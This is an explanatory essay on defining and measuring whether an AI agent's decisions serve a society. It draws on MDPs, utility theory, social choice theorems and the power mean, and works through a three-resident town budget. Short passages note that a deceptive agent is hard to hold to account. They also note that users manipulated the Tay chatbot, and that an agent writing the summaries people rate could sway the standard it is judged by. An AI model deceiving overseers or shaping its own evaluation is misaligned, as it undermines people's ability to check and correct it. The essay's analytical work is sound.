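# Measuring whether an AI agent's decisions serve a society: definitions from utility theory and social choice theory

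## What it means for an AI agent to decide on behalf of a society

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions, often many in a row, without a person approving each one. If an agent sets tax rates or divides a public budget, its decisions affect people who want different things. A good numerical measure of how well it serves them would let anyone compare two agents, or compare one agent with the best that any agent could have done.

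Definitions of what it means to decide on behalf of a society draw mostly on utility theory and social choice theory. Utility theory, which comes from economics, represents how well a person fares with a number, called the person's utility, which is higher for outcomes the person prefers. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences or utilities into one ranking for the group. In AI research, a system is aligned if it behaves as people intend. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) uses both theories to define alignment for an agent that governs.

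Berdoz and Wattenhofer motivate their paper with the example of a parliament that sets taxes and spending at regular intervals. Its few hundred members cannot absorb all the economic data or the pleas of millions of people, so they make educated guesses. An agent could take in far more, but people would need to be able to verify its objective. In their slides for the paper, Berdoz and Wattenhofer reduce the job of government "in theory" to predicting how each course of action would affect society and selecting the one that gives the highest social welfare. This description leaves out who decides what counts as welfare and how people remove a government they dislike, but it is simple enough to express mathematically.

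### A town with three residents

A small invented example makes the formulas easier to check. A town has three residents, and each year an agent chooses one of three budgets, X, Y or Z. Each resident's utility for the year lies between 1 (very bad) and 10 (very good).

| Option | First resident | Second resident | Third resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

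X could be a budget that puts all the money into a road for the first two residents and closes the bus line the third depends on. Y keeps a reduced bus service. Z splits the money three ways and achieves little. Each option's utilities are the same every year, whatever the agent chose before.

The first two residents want X and the third wants Z, so no option is best for everyone. A yearly majority vote would pick X every year and leave the third resident at the bottom of the scale. Whether that is the right result depends on how one combines the table's three columns.

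### Repeated decisions as a Markov decision process

Budgets come round every year, and in real life this year's choice changes what next year's government has to work with. The usual mathematical model for repeated choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its ingredients are these:

- A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a country it would include prices, jobs, public debt and the circumstances of every person. For the town it is simply life under X, Y or Z.
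- An action is something the agent can do, such as raising income tax by one point. The town's agent has three actions.
- Transition probabilities give the odds of each next state after a given action in a given state. A tax cut might raise employment with probability 0.7 and change nothing with probability 0.3. These odds depend only on the current state and the action, which is what "Markov" refers to. If an old debt still matters, the description of the current state has to include it.
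- A reward is a number for how good each step is.
- A policy is a rule for which action, or which mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. "Raise spending when unemployment is above 8 percent, otherwise hold it steady" is a policy. So is tossing a coin each year between X and Z.
- The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is the weight of next year's reward relative to this year's. It is at least 0 and less than 1. The town uses 0.9, so next year's reward counts for 90 percent of this year's, the following year's for 81 percent, and a reward seven years off for slightly less than half.

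The value of a policy is then the sum of its discounted rewards, averaged over everything that chance might do:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, s the starting state, E the average over chance, and rₜ the reward from the choice made t years from now.

For the town, the average of the three utilities can serve as a stand-in for the yearly reward, which gives 6.33 for X, 5.33 for Y and 4 for Z. When the reward is the same every year, the infinite sum equals the yearly reward divided by 1 − γ, or ten times the yearly reward when γ is 0.9. So "always X" has a value of 63.3, "always Y" 53.3 and "always Z" 40. Alternating between X and Z gives 52.3 if the agent begins with X and 51.1 if it begins with Z, because earlier years have more weight. Since utilities run from 1 to 10, every policy has a value between 10 and 100.

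A single choice also has a value, which researchers call the state-action value and write Q(s, a). It is the reward for taking action a now in state s, plus the discounted value of what follows. For example, if the agent picks Z this year and X every year after, the value is 4 + 0.9 × 63.3 = 61, which is 2.3 less than picking X every year. An agent that has the right Q for every action need only pick the action with the highest one.

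The town example is easy because no choice makes later ones worse. If X also drained a reserve that later budgets needed, the action with the highest reward this year might no longer be the best. The agent would then have to look ahead, which is the source of most of the difficulty in governing by this method.

### Checking an agent before or after it has power

People mostly judge AI systems by their past behaviour. In red teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and they treat a system as aligned for as long as they find none. Berdoz and Wattenhofer wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, every measure of alignment worked after the fact. They attributed this to the field's focus on systems that generate text, images or video, where the range of possible inputs and outputs is vast and no single number captures the intended behaviour.

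The claim that everyone waits for misbehaviour looks too sweeping even on the paper's own account. The paper discusses an earlier formal measure by Carles Sierra and colleagues, which scores rules of conduct by how well the resulting states realise a set of shared values. It sets this measure aside because using it requires a calculation over every possible course of events. That objection is about the amount of computation, not about waiting for misbehaviour.

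Their case against relying on tests for an agent that governs is stronger. AI systems are brittle, meaning they can fail badly when conditions differ from those they were built for, and the harm from one bad decision about a whole society could outweigh the benefits of all the good ones. A deceptive agent also remains hard to hold to account.

A further reason is that a policy in an MDP covers every state, while a test record covers only the states that came up. Suppose the town's agent chooses Y throughout a three-year trial. The record fits both "always Y" and "Y for three years, then X forever" equally well. Searching for misconduct would not help choose between the options either. An agent that always picks Z may serve the town poorly without lying or seizing extra powers.

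Berdoz and Wattenhofer want a definition that people can check before they hand over any power. They accept that this requires people to define alignment as a quantity they can measure, and to understand reasonably well, independently of the agent, what each available action would do to society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call this understanding a world model, an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each next state.

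The world model is the weakest part of the plan, because measuring its accuracy exactly would require the true odds, which nobody knows. The paper suggests using a cautious estimate of its accuracy instead, which would have to rest largely on past observation. Checking the agent in advance therefore still requires evidence from experience, but the evidence is about how taxes affect people rather than how the agent behaves. Economists have long gathered such data on taxes, but there may be very little for an action nobody has tried.

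Berdoz and Wattenhofer also compare their proposal with elections, which a reliable alignment mechanism would have to replace under an autonomous government. They remark that no society would trust a human policymaker with hidden motives and an unknown track record. But voters routinely rely on track records, which are evidence after the fact, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer are asking more of an agent than democracies ask of politicians. This seems fair for an agent that nobody can vote out, but much less necessary for one whose decisions a parliament can quickly reverse.

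The AI systems that governments have so far brought into public bodies have little power of their own, and none of those described here can set a tax rate or divide a budget alone. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a system named Diella as a minister and promised that it would take over decisions on public tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) judged the announcement to be political communication. Late in 2026 Rama was only about to start building the new procurement system, in which Diella is to oversee the evaluation of bids while humans keep the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Kazakhstan has gone further, at least formally. In September 2025 its government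 gave a system called SKAI a seat on the board of the national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that the seat carries a vote, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* lists SKAI as having taken part in six of seven meetings that year. But Kazakh company law allows only natural persons as directors, as *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) points out, and human operators must upload SKAI's documents and sign its absentee ballots. The United Arab Emirates made its National Artificial Intelligence System only an advisory member of the cabinet and all federal boards, starting in January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*.

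### The definition and its parts

Berdoz and Wattenhofer define an agent as aligned exactly when every action it takes maximizes expected discounted social welfare. That quantity is the value of a policy in an MDP whose reward is the social welfare of the state each action leads to. Making this definition measurable and checkable takes five parts, each of which can fail separately.

- Utilities. The definition needs a number for each person in each state. In the town these came free with the table. In practice someone has to ask people, and it is far from obvious that one resident's 4 means the same as another's.
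- Aggregation. Some formula must turn three utilities into one figure for the town. By the average, X comes first. By the utility of the worst-off resident, Z does. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a family of formulas, the power mean, that includes both.
- Time and chance. The agent must weigh this year against later ones, and likely results against unlikely ones. The discount factor handles the first and the average over chance the second. Both are choices that a resident could reasonably dispute.
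- Gap. Taken literally, the definition is all or nothing: an agent that makes one slightly inferior choice is not aligned. A more useful measure is the welfare shortfall, the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the agent's. By the average, an agent that always picks Y has a shortfall of 63.3 − 53.3 = 10. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a policy "probably approximately aligned" if, with high probability, its shortfall stays within a set tolerance.
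- Proof. Anyone can check the town's agent with a pocket calculator. Nobody can work out the best policy for a country, so nobody can subtract the agent's value from it. A proof has to start from what people could actually have, an imperfect world model and the answers of a sample of citizens, and show that the errors in both still leave the shortfall within the tolerance.

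## Individual utilities: what the numbers mean and how they are obtained

The first resident of the town has a utility of 9 under X, 8 under Y and 4 under Z. The order of these numbers means only that this person likes X best and Z least. The differences between them, such as 8 being closer to 9 than to 4, are much harder to interpret. But adding up utilities across residents relies on these differences, and on being able to compare them between people.

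### From preferences to numbers

Utility theory begins with a person's preferences and derives the numbers from them. In the 1950s the economist Gérard Debreu proved that this is possible whenever the preferences meet three conditions:

- They are complete. Given any two states, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- They are transitive. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
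- They are continuous. A tiny change in a state never makes it jump past states that were clearly better or worse. A person who would put the smallest gain in health ahead of any sum of money breaks this condition.

A continuous function u then exists such that u(s) ≤ u(s′) exactly when the person likes s′ at least as much as s. (The proof also needs a mild technical condition on the set of states. For a short list of budgets, completeness and transitivity are enough.)

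Debreu's theorem fixes only the order of a person's utilities, so if 9, 8 and 4 represent the first resident's preferences, 100, 2 and 1 do too. Berdoz and Wattenhofer start from this theorem and also assume that everyone's utilities lie between the same fixed minimum and maximum. They point out that this shared scale does not by itself make differences between utilities meaningful, or one person's utilities comparable with another's.

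John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave differences in utility a meaning by looking at choices between lotteries. Harsanyi (2008) sets out the key step in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If the first resident chooses Y for certain over a coin toss between X and Z, then u(Y) > ½u(X) + ½u(Z), which rearranges to u(Y) − u(Z) > u(X) − u(Y). This means that going from Z to Y is a bigger improvement for the resident than going from Y to X.

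Changing the odds of the lottery shows how much bigger one gap in utility is than the other. With utilities of 9, 8 and 4 for X, Y and Z, the first resident is indifferent between Y and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of X and a 20 percent chance of Z, because 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. The second resident, with utilities of 9, 5 and 4, is indifferent when the chance of X is only 20 percent. The two residents rank the budgets identically, and only the lotteries show that Y is nearly as good as X for the first and nearly as bad as Z for the second. The zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

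This method requires more than Debreu's, because people's choices between lotteries must also be consistent. Economists also dispute what it measures. Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected that the numbers express only attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance. For example, a nervous person might choose Y over the coin toss because they dislike coin tosses. Harsanyi rejected the objection, and he has a point when the agent governs, because its decisions expose people to risk and their feelings about risk are therefore relevant. But this does not show that numbers derived from a person's choices between lotteries measure how well that person's life goes.

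### Which facts about the numbers count

The informational basis is the assumption about which facts in the utility numbers are meaningful. Some changes to the numbers lose no information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares them to a switch from centimetres to inches. Each basis is a list of the changes that lose no information. In the table, u is a person's utility, and a and b are constants, with a greater than zero. A subscript i means that each person may have a different constant.

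| Informational basis | Changes that lose no information | A statement it makes meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparable | Any increasing transformation, different for each person | The first resident prefers X to Y, and the third prefers Y to X. |
| Cardinal non-comparable | aᵢu + bᵢ | Going from Z to Y gives the first resident 80 percent of the gain from going to X, and the second resident 20 percent. |
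| Ordinal level comparable | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Under X, the first resident is better off than the third. |
| Cardinal unit comparable | au + bᵢ | A switch from Z to X would give the first resident more than it would cost the third. |
| Cardinal fully comparable | au + b | Under X, the first resident's lead over the third is larger than the first resident's loss from a switch to Z. |
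| Ratio-scale comparable | au | Under X, the first resident is nine times as well off as the third. |

The table has no row for cardinal utilities whose levels can be compared between people but whose differences cannot because, as Harsanyi explains, comparable levels make differences comparable too. If two of one person's utility levels equal two of another person's, the difference between each person's two levels is also the same, which gives an exchange rate between the two scales.

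A formula for social welfare should not depend on features of the numbers that mean nothing. Social choice theorists express this as an invariance condition: if two tables of utilities differ only in such features, the formula must rank the options the same way for both. The more the numbers mean, the fewer such differences there are, and the weaker the condition becomes. The condition is strictest for ordinal non-comparable utilities and most lenient for ratio-scale comparable utilities. A formula that satisfies it for ordinal non-comparable utilities therefore satisfies it for every other kind. The average satisfies it for ratio-scale comparable utilities but not for ordinal non-comparable ones.

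Berdoz and Wattenhofer reverse these implications in their appendix, where they write that ratio-scale invariance implies all the stricter conditions, down to the ordinal non-comparable one. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives the correct direction. The error seems harmless, because Berdoz and Wattenhofer use the correct relation elsewhere, including when they work out which formulas each basis permits.

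Blackorby and Bossert also prove that if utilities cannot be compared between people, cardinal numbers are no more useful than ordinal ones to a formula that ranks options by utilities alone. To rank two options, the formula uses only two numbers per person. For any increasing transformation, some choice of aᵢ and bᵢ changes those two numbers in the same way, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which rules out acceptable formulas for ordinal non-comparable utilities, therefore also holds for cardinal ones, and using von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries alone does not avoid it.

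### One resident on a different scale

In the town, the three utilities add up to 19 for X, 16 for Y and 12 for Z. Multiplying the third resident's numbers by 5 makes them 5, 15 and 20. The sums are then 23 for X and 28 for both Y and Z, so X drops from first place to last. X has the highest sum when the factor is below 2.5, Y when it is between 2.5 and 5, and Z when it is above 5.

The third resident's ranking and choices between lotteries are the same throughout, so no number of observed choices by this person could show which budget has the highest sum. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes the same point about Markov decision processes: doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total without changing which policy is best for that person.

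A common remedy is to give everyone the same range, with 0 for the person's worst option and 1 for the best. Alamdari and colleagues also do this, and it is harmless there because their methods do not depend on anyone's scale. It becomes a substantive assumption when utilities are added up, because someone who barely cares which budget passes then counts as much as someone whose livelihood depends on it.

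The result can also change with the list of options. On the 0-to-1 scale, the town's sums are 2 for X, 1.67 for Y and 1 for Z. If a fourth budget is added with utilities of 1, 1 and 4, the first two residents would hate it, so it becomes the 0 on their scales. The sums are then 2 for X, 2.04 for Y and 1.75 for Z. Adding the fourth budget moves Y ahead of X, even though the fourth budget itself comes last by a wide margin.

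### The dispute over comparing people

Economists once freely compared one person's utility with another's. According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Arthur Pigou and other early welfare economists often argued that an extra dollar adds less to a person's utility the more dollars the person has. They concluded that a dollar is worth less to the rich than to the poor, so a progressive income tax raises total utility.

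Lionel Robbins attacked this kind of reasoning in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). The premise is a comparison between one person's earlier and later dollars, but the conclusion is a comparison between different people's dollars. Reaching that conclusion requires comparing two minds, which Robbins considered an ethical judgement rather than a finding of economics. Arrow later based his theorem on the same view.

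Harsanyi replies that we already compare different people's utilities in everyday life. Someone who cannot use a concert ticket and wonders which friend would enjoy it most is making such a comparison, and nobody finds that absurd. Harsanyi then gives a theoretical basis for the practice. Rᵢ stands for everything about person i that shapes their tastes, such as genes, education and experience, and Aᵢ stands for their circumstances. If psychological laws determine how people fare, then one function V gives everybody's utility as V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ). We know V very imperfectly, so our comparisons are often wrong, but they are still meaningful.

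This answers the charge of meaninglessness better than it solves the practical problem. Each person chooses only with their own R, so multiplying V by 5 for everyone like the third resident would not change any observable choice. Something other than choices has to determine V, whether psychological evidence or, as Robbins would say, an ethical judgement. Harsanyi also conceded that errors are most likely when comparing people from very different cultures and backgrounds, but he thought that few public decisions depend on the really hard cases, such as whether admirers of some esoteric art enjoy it as much as they claim. That is plausible for a decision about a bus line, but an agent that divides a national budget has to compare people from every background.

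Whether welfare can be compared between people also depends on how it is defined. If welfare is a feeling, only the person who has it can observe it directly, so comparisons are hard to justify. If it consists of resources or of what people are able to do, outsiders can observe it, but it no longer rests on each person's own preferences.

In 1970 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a middle position, partial comparability. We may know that the exchange rate between two people's utilities lies within some range without knowing its exact value. Under Sen's proposal, one option is better than another only if its sum is higher at every rate in that range. Suppose the town agrees that the third resident's numbers should be multiplied by a factor between 1 and 4. Y then beats Z at every rate, so the agent can rule out Z, but whether X beats Y remains open. The welfare shortfall also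 becomes a range. For an agent that always picks Y, it is 10 at a factor of 1 and falls to zero at factors of 2.5 and above. Reporting this range seems more honest than reporting a single figure, though the range will sometimes be too wide to be useful.

### Ways of getting the numbers

Whatever view one takes of comparisons, someone has to collect the numbers. Each of the main methods brings its own assumptions.

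- Ratings. People score each option, say from 1 to 10. This is cheap and produces a table like the town's directly. Adding up the scores assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way and that the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9.
- Choices between lotteries. These yield cardinal utilities for each person, provided people handle probabilities consistently. They do not yield comparisons between people, and they take many questions per person.
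- Willingness to pay. People state, or show by their purchases, how much money they would give up for an option. Money looks like a ready-made common unit, but Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note how hard it is to link willingness to pay to utility when wealth is unequal. If the first resident would pay 500 euros for the road and the third only 50 for the bus, the third may simply be poor. Correcting for that requires the comparison that money was supposed to replace.
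- Life-satisfaction surveys. People rate their life as a whole. The surveys assume a shared scale, as ratings do, and cover only conditions that people have already lived through. An agent would need a statistical model to get from those answers to the effect of a new tax. People also adapt: after some years without a bus, the third resident might report a 4 instead of a 1.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's method needs more than any of these surveys provide. The world model predicts possible future states of society, and a sample of citizens report their utility for each. They list one limitation of this method as its assumption that people can observe and evaluate entire social states. Most people can judge a change to their own bus route, but no one can evaluate a state that includes the public debt and the circumstances of every other citizen, so in practice people would rate a summary. Whoever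 writes the summary influences the ratings, so if the agent writes it, the agent influences the standard used to judge its own decisions.

### When people misreport

The residents have answered honestly so far, but they have a reason not to when the agent chooses the option with the highest sum of reported utilities. If all three answer honestly, X wins with a sum of 19, and the third resident gets a utility of 1. Suppose the third resident instead reports 1 for X and 10 for both Y and Z. The reported sums are then 19, 23 and 18, so the agent picks Y, and the third resident's true utility rises to 3. The agent's shortfall is zero when calculated from the reported utilities but 10 when calculated from the true ones.

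If everyone reasons this way, residents give only the highest or lowest rating, and the ratings become votes for or against each budget. A different formula does not remove the incentive to misreport. If the winner is the budget that gives its worst-off resident the highest utility, honest reports lead to Z, but the first resident can report a 1 for Z, which makes Y the winner and raises that resident's utility from 4 to 8.

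In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that the problem is general. No rule for choosing an option from people's rankings has all of these properties:

- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- It always picks a single winner.
- At least three options can win.
- No one person always gets their way.
- Nobody can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

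The *Stanford Encyclopedia* illustrates this with the Borda count, in which each voter gives 4 points to their favourite of four options, 3 to the next, and so on. Among fifteen voters, z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter's true order is y, x, z, w. If this voter submits x, y, w, z instead, x wins by 52 to 51.

The theorem concerns rankings, but Gibbard's proof extends to any procedure that turns people's reports into a decision, including numerical ratings. Richer information therefore does not help here as it does with Arrow's theorem, since people can lie about their utilities even when those utilities are comparable. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list honesty as a property one could ask of a method for combining utilities but do not require it, so their guarantees concern welfare as people report it.

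People can also mislead systems that learn from behaviour instead of questionnaires. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act, infers what they want and then acts to maximize the sum of their utilities. In one simulation, two people each took a path across a small grid with three kinds of features, and the robot inferred a single set of preferences from both paths. The first person liked two of the features about equally. Acting naturally was that person's best strategy when the second person wanted one of those same features, but a misleading path worked better when the second person wanted only the third. Follow-up work by Fickinger and colleagues later that year showed that a computer can quickly find the best misleading path for a widely used family of learning methods, so the difficulty of working out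 a good lie doesn't protect those methods. Fickinger and colleagues also cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that learned from its users. Within a day, pranksters had it posting racist remarks, partly by feeding it extreme material.

This problem has several partial solutions. One works when the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Choosing the median voter's favourite then gives nobody a reason to lie. The town's budgets fit this pattern, and the median choice is X. National budgets have far too many dimensions for this method to work.

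Another approach is to charge people for the losses their reports cause others. If the third resident's exaggeration changes the choice from X to Y, the other two lose 5 points in total. The third resident would have to pay the equivalent of 5 points to gain 2, so exaggerating would not be worthwhile. But the charge has to be in money, which brings back the problem of unequal wealth.

Fickinger and colleagues prefer situations in which people have to live with what they demonstrate, so that misleading the system itself harms them. Their clearest result concerns three voters and three options, with each voter's utilities adding up to 1. If one of the other voters backs your second choice and the other backs your third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, which a random draw resolves, for an expected utility of 1/3. Voting for your second choice makes it win, so lying benefits you whenever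 that option is worth more than 1/3 to you, which is true of a third of all possible utilities. If you must also live with the option you vote for, and that matters as much to you as the group's result, the share falls to a ninth. Something similar could work in the town, because riding the bus every day is harder to fake than a rating, but ridership doesn't measure how much a person would suffer without the bus.

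A weaker requirement is that the gains from lying be small. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines such a requirement for AI systems that learn from people's judgements of their outputs. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can expect to get a policy they prefer by labelling the data according to false preferences, whatever the others do. The relaxed version allows a gain of up to ε. Adding up the town's ratings fails this test for any ε below 2 points a year, because the third resident gains that much from a single exaggerated report.

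## Combining individual utilities into one measure of social welfare

An agent that sets the town's budget needs one ranking of X, Y and Z, but the three residents disagree. It can settle the disagreement with what social choice theorists call a social welfare functional, a rule that takes everyone's utilities for all the options and returns a single ranking, possibly with ties. For example, the rule could rank the options by their average utility or copy the first resident's ranking.

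### Five conditions on the rule

Berdoz and Wattenhofer follow a long line of work in assuming that any reasonable rule meets five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain. The rule returns a ranking whatever utilities people have. Majority voting between pairs of options fails here, as Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, illustrates with an old example. If three people rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, two of them prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x.
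- Invariance to the informational basis. The ranking depends only on the meaningful facts in the utility numbers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ranking of X against Y depends only on people's utilities for X and Y. Stretching everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1 breaks this condition, which is why a hopeless fourth budget could move Y ahead of X.
- Weak Pareto. If everyone is better off under one option than under another, the rule ranks it higher.
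- Anonymity. Swapping utilities between people changes nothing, so it does not matter whose 9 it is.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that these conditions conflict when the rule uses only each person's ranking of the options. With at least three options, any rule that meets unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become society's. Anonymity excludes dictators, so no rule meets all five conditions.

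Arrow's full proof is fairly long, but anonymity allows a short proof for a formula that ranks options by utilities alone. Suppose the town has only two residents, and three options give them utilities of (9, 1), (1, 9), and (10, 2).

1. By anonymity, (9, 1) and (1, 9) tie, because swapping the residents turns one into the other.
2. If only each person's own order means anything, choosing between (10, 2) and (1, 9) is the same problem as choosing between (9, 1) and (1, 9). In both cases the first resident prefers the first option and the second resident prefers the second. So (10, 2) and (1, 9) also tie.
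3. Since (9, 1) and (10, 2) both tie with (1, 9), they tie with each other. But both residents prefer (10, 2), so weak Pareto forbids the tie.

Comparing utilities between people blocks step 2. If levels are comparable, the worst-off resident does better under (10, 2) than under (1, 9), with 2 instead of 1, but equally well under (9, 1) and (1, 9). If differences are comparable, the first resident gains 9 points and the second loses 7 in a move from (1, 9) to (10, 2). Amartya Sen made this approach possible in 1970 by restating Arrow's problem in terms of utilities and which facts about them are meaningful. Cardinal utilities alone, without comparisons between people, don't block step 2.

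Sen's version of the independence condition is also less strict than it looks. The standard approach allows other options to help establish the utilities of X and Y, but not to affect the ranking once those utilities are fixed. Roberts shows why other options are needed with an example of three people, one of whom gains from a change while the other two lose. The gain is larger than either loss, but it may not be larger than both together. Finding out requires measuring the losses against utility differences that involve other options. If a rule could use only the order of the gains and losses between X and Y, it would have to add up the utilities of two chosen people and ignore everybody else.

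### From a ranking to a number

The reward in a Markov decision process must be a number, but a social choice rule may give only a ranking of states. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that for any rule satisfying unrestricted domain, independence, weak Pareto and a mild continuity condition, there is a social welfare function W that converts everyone's utilities in a state into one number. Whenever W is higher for one state than for another, the rule ranks that state higher.

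The theorem works in one direction only, so if two states have the same W, something other than utility may decide between them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer give an AI agent's judgement as an example and conclude that such tie-breakers "cannot be detrimental to the society". That is too strong if W is the utility of the worst-off person. Utilities of (4, 4, 4) and (9, 9, 4) then tie, and the agent can pick (4, 4, 4) without violating weak Pareto, since the third resident is no better off under (9, 9, 4). The leximin rule avoids this by comparing the next-worst-off people whenever the worst-off are tied. But leximin is not continuous, and no single number can represent it when utilities can take any value in a range, so it cannot serve as an ordinary reward.

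Roberts also claimed that W is continuous. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (Hammond, 2020) gives a two-person counterexample that meets the original conditions but has a welfare measure that is discontinuous where both utilities are zero. A slightly stronger condition repairs the theorem. The error matters little here, because anyone who uses the power mean has already accepted a continuous measure.

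### The power mean

Berdoz and Wattenhofer take W from a single family, the power mean. For N people with utilities u₁ to u_N, it is

W_q = ( (u₁^q + u₂^q + … + u_N^q) / N )^(1/q)

The lower q is, the more weight W_q gives to low utilities. W_q approaches the minimum utility as q falls towards minus infinity, and the maximum as q rises towards infinity. The formula is undefined at q = 0, where its limit is the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of all the utilities.

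Here are three members of the family applied to the town:

| Measure | X | Y | Z | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 6.33 | 5.33 | 4 | X |
| Geometric mean (q = 0) | 4.33 | 4.93 | 4 | Y |
| Minimum (q = minus infinity) | 1 | 3 | 4 | Z |

X has the highest welfare when q is above about 0.32, Z when q is below about −2.98, and Y in between. An agent that always picks Y has a welfare shortfall of zero at q = 0, but of 10 under both the average and the minimum. Calling this agent "aligned" is therefore meaningful only for a specified q.

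### Which values of q are allowed

The informational basis limits the choice of q. The middle column below gives the values of q that Berdoz and Wattenhofer list for each basis, citing Roberts's 1980 results. The right column gives what their five conditions permit.

| Informational basis | Values of q they list | What the five conditions permit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal or cardinal non-comparable | None | Nothing |
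| Ordinal level comparable | Plus or minus infinity | The utility at any fixed position, such as the worst-off, the median or the best-off person |
| Cardinal unit comparable | 1 | The average |
| Cardinal fully comparable | 1, plus or minus infinity | These and many others, such as half the average plus half the minimum |
| Ratio-scale comparable | Every q | Every power mean and many other formulas |

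Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that under unit comparability, where only differences in utility can be compared between people, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Anonymity, which requires treating everyone alike, makes the weights equal.

The rows for level, full and ratio-scale comparability leave out some valid rules. If only utility levels are comparable, an agent could rank budgets by the median resident's utility, which is 9 for X, 5 for Y and 4 for Z. Under full comparability, it could use half the average plus half the minimum, which gives 3.67 for X, 4.17 for Y and 4 for Z. This blend meets all five conditions but is not a power mean.

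A further condition, separability, excludes the blend. It requires that people who fare equally well under two options not affect how the rule ranks those options. Suppose a decision gives the first two residents either 9 and 3 or 6 and 5, and leaves the third unaffected. If the third resident has a utility of 1, the blend ranks 9 and 3 higher, with scores of 2.67 and 2.5. If the third has a utility of 10, it ranks 6 and 5 higher, with scores of 6 and 5.17. According to Roberts, adding separability to full comparability leaves only rules that focus on the worst-off, the best-off or the total, which matches the shorter list. Blackorby and Bossert likewise need both separability and continuity to derive power formulas from ratio-scale comparability.

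Berdoz and Wattenhofer mention "small technical assumptions", but separability is a substantive ethical claim. It lets an agent judge a local decision without finding out how everyone else in the country is doing, which is useful to any agent that has to survey people. However, one can reasonably hold that the first two residents' claims depend on whether someone else is much worse off than either of them.

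Even full comparability constrains the rule tightly. Roberts supposes that a society of two people considers utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good. Because only the relative sizes of differences are meaningful, it must also consider (9, 12) and (6, 18) as good as (10, 10), so its attitude to slight inequality determines its attitude to extreme inequality. The rule also cannot depend on whether everyone is destitute or everyone is rich, because adding the same amount to all the utilities does not change how it ranks outcomes.

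Most of the power mean family therefore depends on ratio-scale comparability, the most demanding basis in the table. It requires a meaningful zero, which the town's ratings from 1 to 10 do not have. If we added 10 to every rating, so that the scale ran from 11 to 20, the geometric mean would be 15.8 for X, 15.2 for Y and 14 for Z, and X would win instead of Y. X would still have the highest average, and Z the highest minimum. Someone who chooses a q such as 0 or −2 also has to justify where the scale begins, and I know of no survey question that settles this.

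### Deriving the power mean from axioms

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, sets out in full what it takes to arrive at the power mean. The first five axioms are standard:

1. Welfare rises when someone's utility rises and nobody's falls.
2. It does not matter who has which utility.
3. Welfare has no jumps.
4. Unaffected people do not influence the ranking (separability).
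5. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number does not change the ranking.

Separability and continuity imply that welfare depends on a sum in which each person contributes some function of their own utility. The axiom that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged then restricts that function to a power or a logarithm. Together, these axioms determine how the formula ranks outcomes, but not the size of the numbers it produces.

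Cousins adds two axioms to set the scale of welfare. If everyone's utility doubles, welfare doubles, and if everyone has a utility of 1, welfare is 1. Only the power mean satisfies all seven axioms. The two added axioms put welfare in the same units as utility, which matters for measuring alignment. A welfare shortfall of 10 in the town is then equivalent to everyone losing one point of utility in each of ten undiscounted years.

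The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, another axiom, limits q to at most 1. It requires that welfare not fall when the average utility stays the same and nobody's utility moves further from it. For example, taking one point from the first resident under Y and giving it to the third changes the utilities from (8, 5, 3) to (7, 5, 4). The geometric mean rises from 4.93 to 5.19, but the power mean with q = 2 falls from 5.72 to 5.48. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list the transfer principle but don't require it, so an agent that prefers inequality for its own sake would also count as aligned under their definition.

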